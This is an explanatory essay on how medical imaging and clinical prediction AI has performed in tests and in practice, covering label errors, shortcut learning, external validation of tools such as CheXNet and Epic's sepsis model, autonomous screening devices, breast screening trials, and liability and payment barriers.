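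Even the answer form can affect a test's result. In the 2018 study by Rajpurkar and colleagues, fully qualified radiologists detected only 49.5% of masses, against 75.4% for the software. The radiologists had often seen the abnormality but ticked "nodule", the word for a smaller growth. When the researchers merged the two categories, the radiologists' sensitivity was 66.7% and the software's was 72.3%, which cut the software's lead from 26 percentage points to about 6. In practice, a patient with a suspicious growth in the lung would probably have had further tests whichever label the radiologist chose.

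Newer models have weakened the objection about single findings. The general-purpose models in the RadLE 2.0 benchmark try to name the diagnosis in many kinds of cases, which CheXNet could not do. But the problems with missing patient history and doctors' votes come from the design of the test, so they can affect a study of any model.

### The dispute over the training labels

Critics of CheXNet also objected to the labels in ChestX-ray14. Radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question, and they don't list everything in the image. For a patient in intensive care, a radiologist may write only that the lines and tubes are stable, and a program that searches the text may then label the X-ray as normal. Several of the 14 labels also overlap. Pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration can all describe the same cloudy patch on a lung.

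Gichoya and Borstelmann report that Oakden-Rayner compared several hundred of the X-rays with their labels and judged about half of the labels correct, and only 30% to 40% of those for pneumonia. Jeremy Howard, who had founded a medical imaging company, put the accuracy of the pneumonia labels at 60%. The claimed accuracy of the text search was above 90%. These figures may conflict less than they appear to, because a program can extract a report's wording correctly even when that wording describes the image poorly.

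Rajpurkar replied that most of these concerns did not apply to CheXNet's result, because Stanford radiologists had labelled the test images. Jeremy Irvin, the paper's other lead author, saw the result as evidence that a network can learn valuable patterns from noisy data. This is a good answer to the charge that many labels were wrong, because random mistakes in the training data make learning harder but can't raise a score on a separately labelled test.

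Careful labelling by radiologists helps less when the labels go together with something else in the image. Doctors treat many cases of pneumothorax, in which leaking air collapses a lung, by putting a tube into the chest, and most of the X-rays with that label show a tube. A network could learn to find the tube and still get the right answer on test images from the same hospital, however accurate the labels were. The 2018 paper includes an example consistent with this, in which the software correctly reported a pneumothorax but the map of the areas that had influenced it highlighted the chest tube. Software that relies on tubes will do worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

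The Stanford team acknowledged that some labels were wrong. For CheXNeXt, it trained a group of networks on the original labels, used them to add labels that seemed to be missing, and then trained new networks on the revised labels. Performance improved on 11 conditions and worsened on three. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* notes that both text searches and single readers can introduce errors, and describes a later project that used adjudicated labels.

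### Prediction as one part of a decision

Hinton's advice about training would not have followed even if every parity result had been sound, as three economists at the University of Toronto argued at the time. One of them, Ajay Agrawal, had founded the organisation that hosted Hinton's talk, and told the same conference that AI would make prediction dramatically cheaper, according to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence*. Agrawal, Gans and Avi Goldfarb developed the idea in *Prediction Machines* (2018).

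In this sense, a diagnosis is a prediction, because it uses what a doctor has (the image) to estimate what the doctor doesn't know (whether the patient is ill). Deciding what to do also requires judging how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose that software gives a patient a 5% chance of cancer. Let *B* be the benefit of a biopsy to someone who has cancer and *H* its harm to someone who doesn't. At a probability *p*, a biopsy is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *H* / (*B* + *H*). The patient should therefore have the biopsy if the benefit is 30 times the harm, which puts the threshold at about 3%, but not if it is 10 times the harm, which puts it at about 9%. More accurate software would give a better estimate of *p*, but someone would still have to decide how *B* compares with *H*.

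The book has a subsection on Hinton's statement and names five roles in medical imaging that people would keep, in a list that Gans quotes. People would choose which image to take, use live images during procedures, interpret the machine's output, train machines on new technologies, and overrule the machine when they disagreed with it, perhaps because they had information it lacked.

The list shows that radiology involves more than reading images, but it doesn't include how many people these roles would employ. Some might need very few. A screening programme can weigh missed disease against false alarms once, set a cut-off, and let the software apply it to every patient. A small number of specialists could train machines on new technologies. Overruling the machine because of a patient's history requires a doctor for each case, but that could be the doctor who ordered the scan rather than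 a radiologist.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb recognised part of this problem. They wrote that radiologists' future depended on whether radiologists were the best people for the five roles, and that other specialists might take over or a new job might combine radiology with the analysis of biopsies. They also expected humans to keep the roles "at least in the short and medium term", a forecast much harder to check than Hinton's, which specified five or ten years.

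## 2018 to 2021: the models are tried in other hospitals

CheXNet's training and test images all came from one hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, so its score couldn't show how well it would work elsewhere. A distribution shift is a difference, for instance in patients, scanners or labels, between the cases used to train or test a model and the cases it is used on in practice. Researchers usually use external validation to find out how much such a shift matters.

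A shift does the most damage when a model has learned a shortcut, a feature that often appears with a disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. Chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs are an example. Testing on new images from the same hospital won't expose a shortcut, because it works there too.

Four studies published between 2018 and 2021 found serious problems with models that had scored well on tests. The causes differed, and inaccurate software was only one of them.

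### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the NIH, Mount Sinai in New York, and Indiana University's network. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and on images from elsewhere.

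The AUC was significantly lower on images from hospitals not used in training in three of the five comparisons. The version trained on NIH images fell from 0.750 at the NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the version trained on Mount Sinai images fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at the NIH. The version trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together, but only 0.815 in Indiana.

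The 0.931 overstated the model's skill. This version scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's, about the same as the versions trained at a single hospital. It did better on the combined set because 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. The researchers calculated that a program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have an AUC of 0.861, even though it couldn't distinguish between patients at the same hospital. So the model probably lost little real skill in Indiana.

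The team trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without it. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays every time. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even within Mount Sinai a model could use the scanner as a clue to the diagnosis.

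To test whether networks use such differences, the team built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Exactly 5% of the patients in every set had pneumonia, but the team varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
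| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. The more uneven the rates were, the better it did at home and the worse it did in Indiana. So a developer who picked the version with the highest home score would have picked the worst one for a new hospital. This is strong evidence that the network used the shortcut, because the sets were designed to differ only in how uneven the rates were.

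The evidence on the size of the drop is weaker. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 95% interval around the 0.815 is 0.745 to 0.885, and the two comparisons that showed no significant drop could easily have missed one. The hospitals' X-rays were also labelled differently. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's counted a case whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which explains some of that hospital's very high pneumonia rate.

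Still, the version trained on both hospitals would have been hard to use in Indiana. At a cut-off that caught 38 of the 39 cases, it flagged 77% of the X-rays without pneumonia, or about 2,900 false alarms.

### Photographs that the software rejected

Google's software for diabetic retinopathy had already passed an external validation, with an AUC of 0.99 on photographs from three French hospitals. When Google took the technology to clinics in Thailand, the main problem was the photographs it received.

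Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of those patients every year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and getting a result could take up to ten weeks. Google's software could in principle return one in under ten minutes. These figures come from *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article about a study by Google researchers. For that study, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were using the software.

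Google had designed the software to reject any photograph below a certain quality. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their images. (In Google's earlier American test set, about 12% of the photographs were not fully readable.) The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. The software ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections also caused delays. One nurse reported screening only 10 patients in the first two hours of a morning.

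Rejecting poor photographs was reasonable, because software that graded them anyway might miss disease hidden by blur. The harm came mostly from automatically referring the patients whose photographs were rejected. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records instead. This saved patients unnecessary journeys, but it gave the specialists back some of the work that the software was supposed to take over. Software that rejects a fifth of the images can replace at most four fifths of the specialists' reading, however accurate it is on the rest.

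The study was about how clinics worked, so it can't show whether patients kept more of their sight. It also found that the tool helped nurses, who could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with the tool.

Google kept developing the product. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that the product had screened more than 200,000 patients in several countries, and advises other developers to train on data as varied in quality as the data clinics produce. Image quality remains a problem for other products. Lin et al. (2026) found that low resolution and blur still substantially reduce the accuracy of a model that detects fractures.

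### Sepsis alerts that followed the doctors' suspicion

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records at more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that recalculates every patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. The first version was a fairly simple statistical formula rather than a neural network. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Nobody meant it to replace a doctor. Its reported AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

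Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis (also described in Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

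Even this overstates how useful the alerts were, since doctors had already recognised many of the cases. Of the 6,971 patients the software flagged, only 183, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

Singh blamed the way Epic had defined sepsis, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded risk scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that Epic had chosen a less useful question. Some of the fall to 0.63 therefore comes from a stricter test, not from moving to a new hospital.

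University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 adults that measured how much the timing of predictions mattered. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when they used only those from before a blood culture, the test for bacteria in the blood, was ordered. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs in the record that a doctor was already worried.

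This shortcut is harder to catch than the one in the pneumonia study. Doctors everywhere order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis, so the model could pass external validation at many hospitals and still warn doctors only of sepsis they already suspected. Zech and colleagues had warned that a model which relies on common medical practice, such as putting in a chest tube, might do well at every hospital but have little clinical value. To find such a shortcut, researchers have to cut off the data at a point when a prediction would still be useful.

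### COVID-19 studies that couldn't show whether the models worked

In 2020 hundreds of research teams trained models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans, or to predict how ill a patient would become. For *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for all such studies from the first nine months of that year and found 2,212 candidates. The final version of their review, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021, examined 62 in detail and judged that none of the models had potential clinical use. MIT Technology Review (2021) describes a second review, led by Laure Wynants, of 232 algorithms for diagnosing patients or predicting the course of the disease. The reviewers judged none fit for clinical use and only two promising enough to test further.

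Many of the faults were in the data. Sixteen of the 62 studies compared images of adults with COVID-19 to pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, so a network could score well by telling children from adults. Other teams used what Roberts and colleagues called "Frankenstein datasets", which were assembled from older datasets and released under new names. One team tested its model on a dataset it believed was external, but that dataset contained both of the datasets the model had been trained on. Counting that study, only 13 of the 62 had attempted external validation.

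In an experiment that the review cites, researchers removed the lungs from the X-rays. From what remained, a network could still identify which dataset an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

Some shortcuts would have remained even with better data. Patients who are too ill to stand are usually X-rayed from the front instead of from behind, so a network can learn to associate that view with severe disease.

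The X-ray studies in the review reported accuracies between 88% and 99% for the two most successful types of network, but these figures are almost no guide to how the models would have performed in a hospital. The studies were too weak to show whether the models were good or bad. Roberts and colleagues also excluded more than 250 papers, including some from leading journals, because the documentation was inadequate, and a few of those models may have worked. The researchers who built the models were in a hurry and had few images. I wouldn't expect the same failure rate from a careful team with two years and a good dataset, though such a team would face the same temptations in choosing its data.

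### How much accuracy models lose now

The best recent estimate of the drop is for tools that use medical records, not images. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and compared the results with Epic's own.

| What the tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside studies |
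|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |

The loss ranges from almost nothing to about 0.15, so a hospital cannot correct a developer's figure by subtracting a standard amount. Results also differ widely between hospitals, which an average does not show. In one of the sepsis studies, the AUC at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

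Some of these losses occurred more because the patients were harder to rank by risk than because the software was faulty. The largest of the three studies of the end-of-life index covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found an AUC of 0.82. The other two included only cancer patients and found AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71. Even a sound model would score lower among patients with advanced cancer, because two of them are harder to rank than a healthy 66-year-old and a dying one.

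Accuracy can also fall within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a model to detect COVID-19 on X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on a first set of X-rays from that institution and 0.67 on a second, which covered much of the same period but ended almost a year later. Hospitals therefore need to keep monitoring the software after they install it.

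Training on data from several hospitals, an obvious remedy, can itself create a shortcut if disease rates differ between the hospitals, as the pneumonia experiment shows. Foundation models, which developers train on very large and varied collections before adapting them to a task, may depend less on any one hospital's practices. They could still learn a shortcut during adaptation, as the networks in the pneumonia study did after first being trained on a large collection of everyday photographs.

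Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, shows the clearest improvement. Epic replaced the formula with a more flexible method, adopted a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one at the same places, and this time the results were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. For predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, which suggests that the new model does much more than reflect what clinicians already suspect.

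All four health systems had supplied data for the tuning, so this wasn't external validation in the strict sense. The study doesn't show how the model would perform at a hospital that installed it without tuning. The researchers also had to leave out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count.

Despite the new model's better AUC, staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, mainly because so few patients are about to develop it at any given moment. The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or get far more false alarms. Each hospital has to find its own setting, which takes staff and data that smaller hospitals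 may not have. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new model, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

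## 2018 to 2026: some software is allowed to read images without a doctor

Epic's sepsis models raise alerts, and a nurse or doctor decides what to do about each one. Most medical AI likewise leaves the decision to a professional. By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled devices, roughly three quarters of them for radiology, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*. Nearly all of the radiology products are assistive software, which requires a professional to review its output, unlike autonomous software.

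Autonomous software has to meet stricter demands because nobody is there to catch its mistakes. A radiologist can ignore an assistive program's reading of a blurred X-ray. According to Dark Daily, an autonomous program has to detect the blur itself and withhold a result, and it also has to recognise images from unfamiliar equipment.

A software fault can also harm far more people than one doctor's bad habit. Suppose a national programme screens 250,000 women a month and 1,500 of them have breast cancer. A fault that made the software clear an extra 2% of the cancers would affect 30 women a month. Since no one reads the images that the software clears, the first sign of the fault might be tumours that appear a year later.

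### Diabetic eye disease

On 11 April 2018, the FDA permitted the sale of IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic system in any field of medicine (FDA, 2018). Like Google's software in Thailand, it detects diabetic retinopathy, but it is used in family doctors' offices. A member of staff photographs the patient's retinas with a Topcon NW400 camera and uploads the pictures (Lee, American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). If the pictures are clear enough, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months (Managed Healthcare Executive). The FDA permitted its use only for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

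Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the trial behind the approval, which enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The sites' own staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider pictures and cross-sectional scans of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded them to provide the reference answer. The centre could grade 852 patients:

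| Software's output | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Screen again in 12 months | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| No result, images too poor | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 208 | 644 | 852 |

After statistical adjustment, the sensitivity was 87.2% and the specificity was 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the company had discussed with the FDA, although the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8%.

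The software cleared 581 patients, or 68%, without a specialist's help. About one in 23 of those cleared had disease serious enough that it should have referred them, but it did refer all 16 patients with the most advanced form. The way the researchers recruited some patients raised the number with disease, so the software would probably clear a larger share in an ordinary clinic.

An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the fall. In the laboratory test, the experts had graded the same photographs that the software saw, so it wasn't penalized for missing disease that the photographs didn't show. Ophthalmologists who looked into the eye directly also missed disease, with sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% in earlier studies that used the same grading standard.

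The approval covered one disease. The software cleared six patients who had a possible sign of glaucoma, and the researchers estimated that about two of them would have it.

### Few clinics use the eye software

IDx accepted liability for its system's mistakes. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, argues that a family doctor who uses the system is handing over a decision, so the maker should answer for mistakes. The American Medical Association has since adopted this position as policy, according to its *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*. Imaging Technology News reports that IDx bought insurance to cover injuries to patients. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the arrangement "innovative but exceptional".

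The American Diabetes Association supported autonomous eye exams in its 2020 standards of care, and the body that sets quality measures for US health plans began to count them, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. In January 2021 the exams got their own billing code, and Medicare and private insurers pay for them.

Few clinics used IDx-DR, even though it had passed a realistic trial and regulators, insurers and its maker had removed the main legal and financial obstacles. Between 2021 and 2023, clinics billed the code only 3,440 times in 154,136 imaging encounters for diabetic eye disease, or 2.2%, according to Eyes On Eyecare (2025). The code also covers competing products such as EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020. The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but a clinic can own it and rarely use it.

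One likely reason is that a clinic receives about $40 for the exam and must pay for the camera, staff time and software. Another is that American clinics do little of this imaging in the first place. A study of health records found that fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had any retinal imaging, according to Ophthalmology Times.

Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had their recommended eye exams at the time of the trial, so many patients who used the software would otherwise have had no exam. This limits how much work the software can take from eye specialists, and it may even send them more. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins clinics and found that AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients going to an eye clinic. Abràmoff was one of the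 researchers.

Software can replace people more easily in a country that already pays them to grade retinal photographs. In a Scottish test on 11 years of past screenings, software could have reduced the share that people needed to grade to about 44%, according to Retinal Physician. Singapore's national programme uses software to sort photographs before people check some of them, and economists estimate that this lowers screening costs by 20%.

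### Normal chest X-rays

The Lithuanian company Oxipit received a CE mark for ChestLink in March 2022, according to AuntMinnie. The mark allows Oxipit to sell ChestLink in the European Union. ChestLink issues the final report on a chest X-ray when it is highly confident that nothing is wrong, and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist.

Before a clinic can use the software unsupervised, Oxipit runs it on the clinic's past X-rays to find out how many it could report alone. People then check its reports during a supervised phase, as HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* describes. Before certification, the software had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision.

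The share that it can handle depends mostly on how healthy the patients are:

| Patients | Share of chest X-rays cleared by the software |
|---|---|
| Finnish primary care, retrospective study | about 18% |
| Kaunas City Polyclinic, Lithuania, all chest X-rays | 26% |
| Sites using another Oxipit product, average | 30% (range 17% to 47%) |
| Work-related health checks at one clinic | about 80% |

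Only the last row describes reports that the software issued alone. The other rows are estimates of what it could do. All the figures come from Oxipit, and the Finnish one is derived from the company's summary of a preprint by researchers in Finland. In that study of 9,579 X-rays, ChestLink flagged 99.8% of the abnormal ones, missing about ten, but cleared only 36.4% of the normal ones and left the rest to radiologists.

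There is some evidence of routine use. Kaunas City Polyclinic, which takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year, uses ChestLink for check-ups of employees and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Oxipit says the examining doctor at the clinic in the last row can proceed without waiting for a radiologist. Both clinics use ChestLink for people who are mostly well and need a certificate.

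British hospitals can't use ChestLink this way. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain that the country's rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off every report. The rules apply despite a 30% shortfall in radiologists and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report. In a survey they cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

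Nash and colleagues think autonomous reporting could ease the shortage, but they point out that hospitals would no longer be able to find errors in their usual way, by comparing one reader's report with another's. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software clears. They also note that a report involves more than the image. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray looks normal.

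### Two large trials in breast screening

MASAI, a trial led from Lund University in Sweden, and PRAIM, a study in Germany's national screening programme, made autonomous breast screening plausible, although radiologists still read every mammogram in both. They are also the strongest evidence that good results on tests can carry over into practice, because they measured what happened to women at ordinary screening appointments.

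Both countries normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to this standard screening or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

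The PRAIM study didn't reduce the number of readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Software from the Berlin company Vara labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal". If a radiologist judged a mammogram clear but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

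| | MASAI, two readers | MASAI, with AI | PRAIM, two readers | PRAIM, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 | 201,079 | 260,739 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 20 | 22 | 38.3 | 37.4 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 | not yet known | not yet known |

MASAI's recall figures come from an interim analysis of its first 80,033 women. Radiologists' reading workload in the trial fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Because at least one person read every mammogram, the design could not have cut the workload by much more than half.

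The last row matters because screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm. If the extra cancers in the AI group were dangerous, fewer women in that group should later have found a tumour between screenings. About 82 did, compared with 93 in the other group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result met their standard, but the trial doesn't prove that AI reduced these cancers.

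The ASCO Post also reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer cancers per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers might have done no harm if they had been found at the next screening or never found, yet they still raise the measured sensitivity. But most of them were small invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, the kind screening is meant to find.

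In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. They could see the "normal" labels in their worklists, and some used the AI viewer for those cases and switched to other software for the difficult ones. The researchers had to change their analysis to correct for this, giving more weight to cases that were about equally likely to end up in either group. The correction made a large difference, as the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women before it and the control group had 38.4. Several of the researchers' checks supported the corrected figures, but I would trust the recall result less than one from a randomised trial. Bunk is also Vara's co-founder.

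Ductal carcinoma in situ, the early form that also became more common with CAD, accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women in PRAIM. Invasive cancers accounted for the other 0.4, an increase that could be due to chance.

PRAIM still shows that the software had improved greatly since CAD. The safety net interrupted radiologists in fewer than 1% of cases, and these alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts. Lehman's team had estimated that CAD users would have to dismiss thousands of false marks for each extra cancer they found. It also helped that the radiologists in PRAIM gave their own opinion before they saw any marks.

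The "normal" label may also have led radiologists to miss cancers through automation bias. They found a cancer in about one in 7,700 mammograms labelled normal when they used the AI viewer, and in one in 4,300 when neither radiologist used it. But these figures are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists chose which viewer to use, which could also explain the difference.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

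On 2 September 2026 Vara announced European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads each mammogram the software doesn't report as normal, and the certificate doesn't cover women with symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

The Next Web points out that PRAIM, which Vara presents as the main evidence, tested a different way of using the software. Eisemann and colleagues came closest to testing the new mode when they calculated, in the PRAIM paper, what would have happened if nobody had read the 56.7% of mammograms that the software labelled normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with two unaided readers, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists would have lost the chance to find 45 cancers among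 about 262,000 women. Some other women with normal labels may have had cancers that everyone missed, and the researchers need two to three more years of follow-up to count them.

Removing 56.7% of the mammograms would remove a smaller share of the reading time. Radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram labelled normal and 67 seconds on any other. The normal ones made up 59% of that group's mammograms but only about 46% of its reading time.

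Vara built a monitoring system called ATMON around the software. It tracks each site's equipment, daily performance, recall rate and cancer detection rate. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading everything. A recent British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, suggests that such monitoring is necessary. Researchers ran Google's mammography software on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care. They found a distribution shift and had to reset the software's threshold.

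But some of these signals are slow to reveal a problem. A typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month and would find around 12 cancers, though chance alone could move that number between about 6 and 19. If the software began to miss a tenth of the cancers, the drop might not be clear until a site had found about 400, which would take nearly three years. Pooling results from all the sites would reveal a drop sooner but could hide a fault that affected only one of them. Changes in equipment or in the share of mammograms labelled normal would show up much sooner, so a good monitoring system has to rely heavily on signals like these, along with regular human checks.

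There is no evidence yet that the autonomous mode is in routine use. Vara itself wrote that screening programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". National guidelines set how many people read a mammogram, and Germany's require two. Vara's assistive products are already common there, so the autonomous mode could spread quickly if the guidelines changed.

### Who pays for a mistake, and who pays for the reading

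Liability would be another obstacle for a hospital in the United States. If a doctor misses a cancer and the patient sues, the doctor's malpractice insurance normally pays. According to AJMC (2026), US law holds doctors responsible for malpractice whether or not they used AI, and no federal statute assigns a share of the blame to the software. Hospitals can be liable too.

When no doctor has read the image, the insurer may refuse to pay. One policy that Dark Daily quotes covers only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed and states that "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software". Another has a clause called an "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that used autonomous software under such a policy would have to pay for any harm itself or persuade the maker to do so. IDx accepted that responsibility, but Seth writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t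 remove risk* that makers of radiology software generally disclaim it.

Insurers have specific reasons to be cautious about AI. They can estimate the cost of insuring a radiologist from decades of claims, and different radiologists' mistakes are largely independent. But if a faulty update makes software miss the same kind of cancer in 50 hospitals, all the claims arrive together. Better average accuracy wouldn't solve this problem, though several years of claims data might, as might a maker with enough money to cover the losses.

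Payment rules also discourage autonomous radiology. Medicare pays for a radiology study only if a physician makes the final reading, so a hospital that leaves out the radiologist saves the cost of the reading but loses the Medicare payment. Payers can make exceptions, as they did with the billing code for autonomous eye exams, but that code's low use suggests that payment alone may not be enough to get such software adopted.

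### The claim that hospitals could replace radiologists now

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. On 25 March 2026 he told a panel of hospital executives, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", if the hospitals were ready to take on the regulations. He proposed that AI read mammograms first and that radiologists check only the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said such a change would be "a game-changer".

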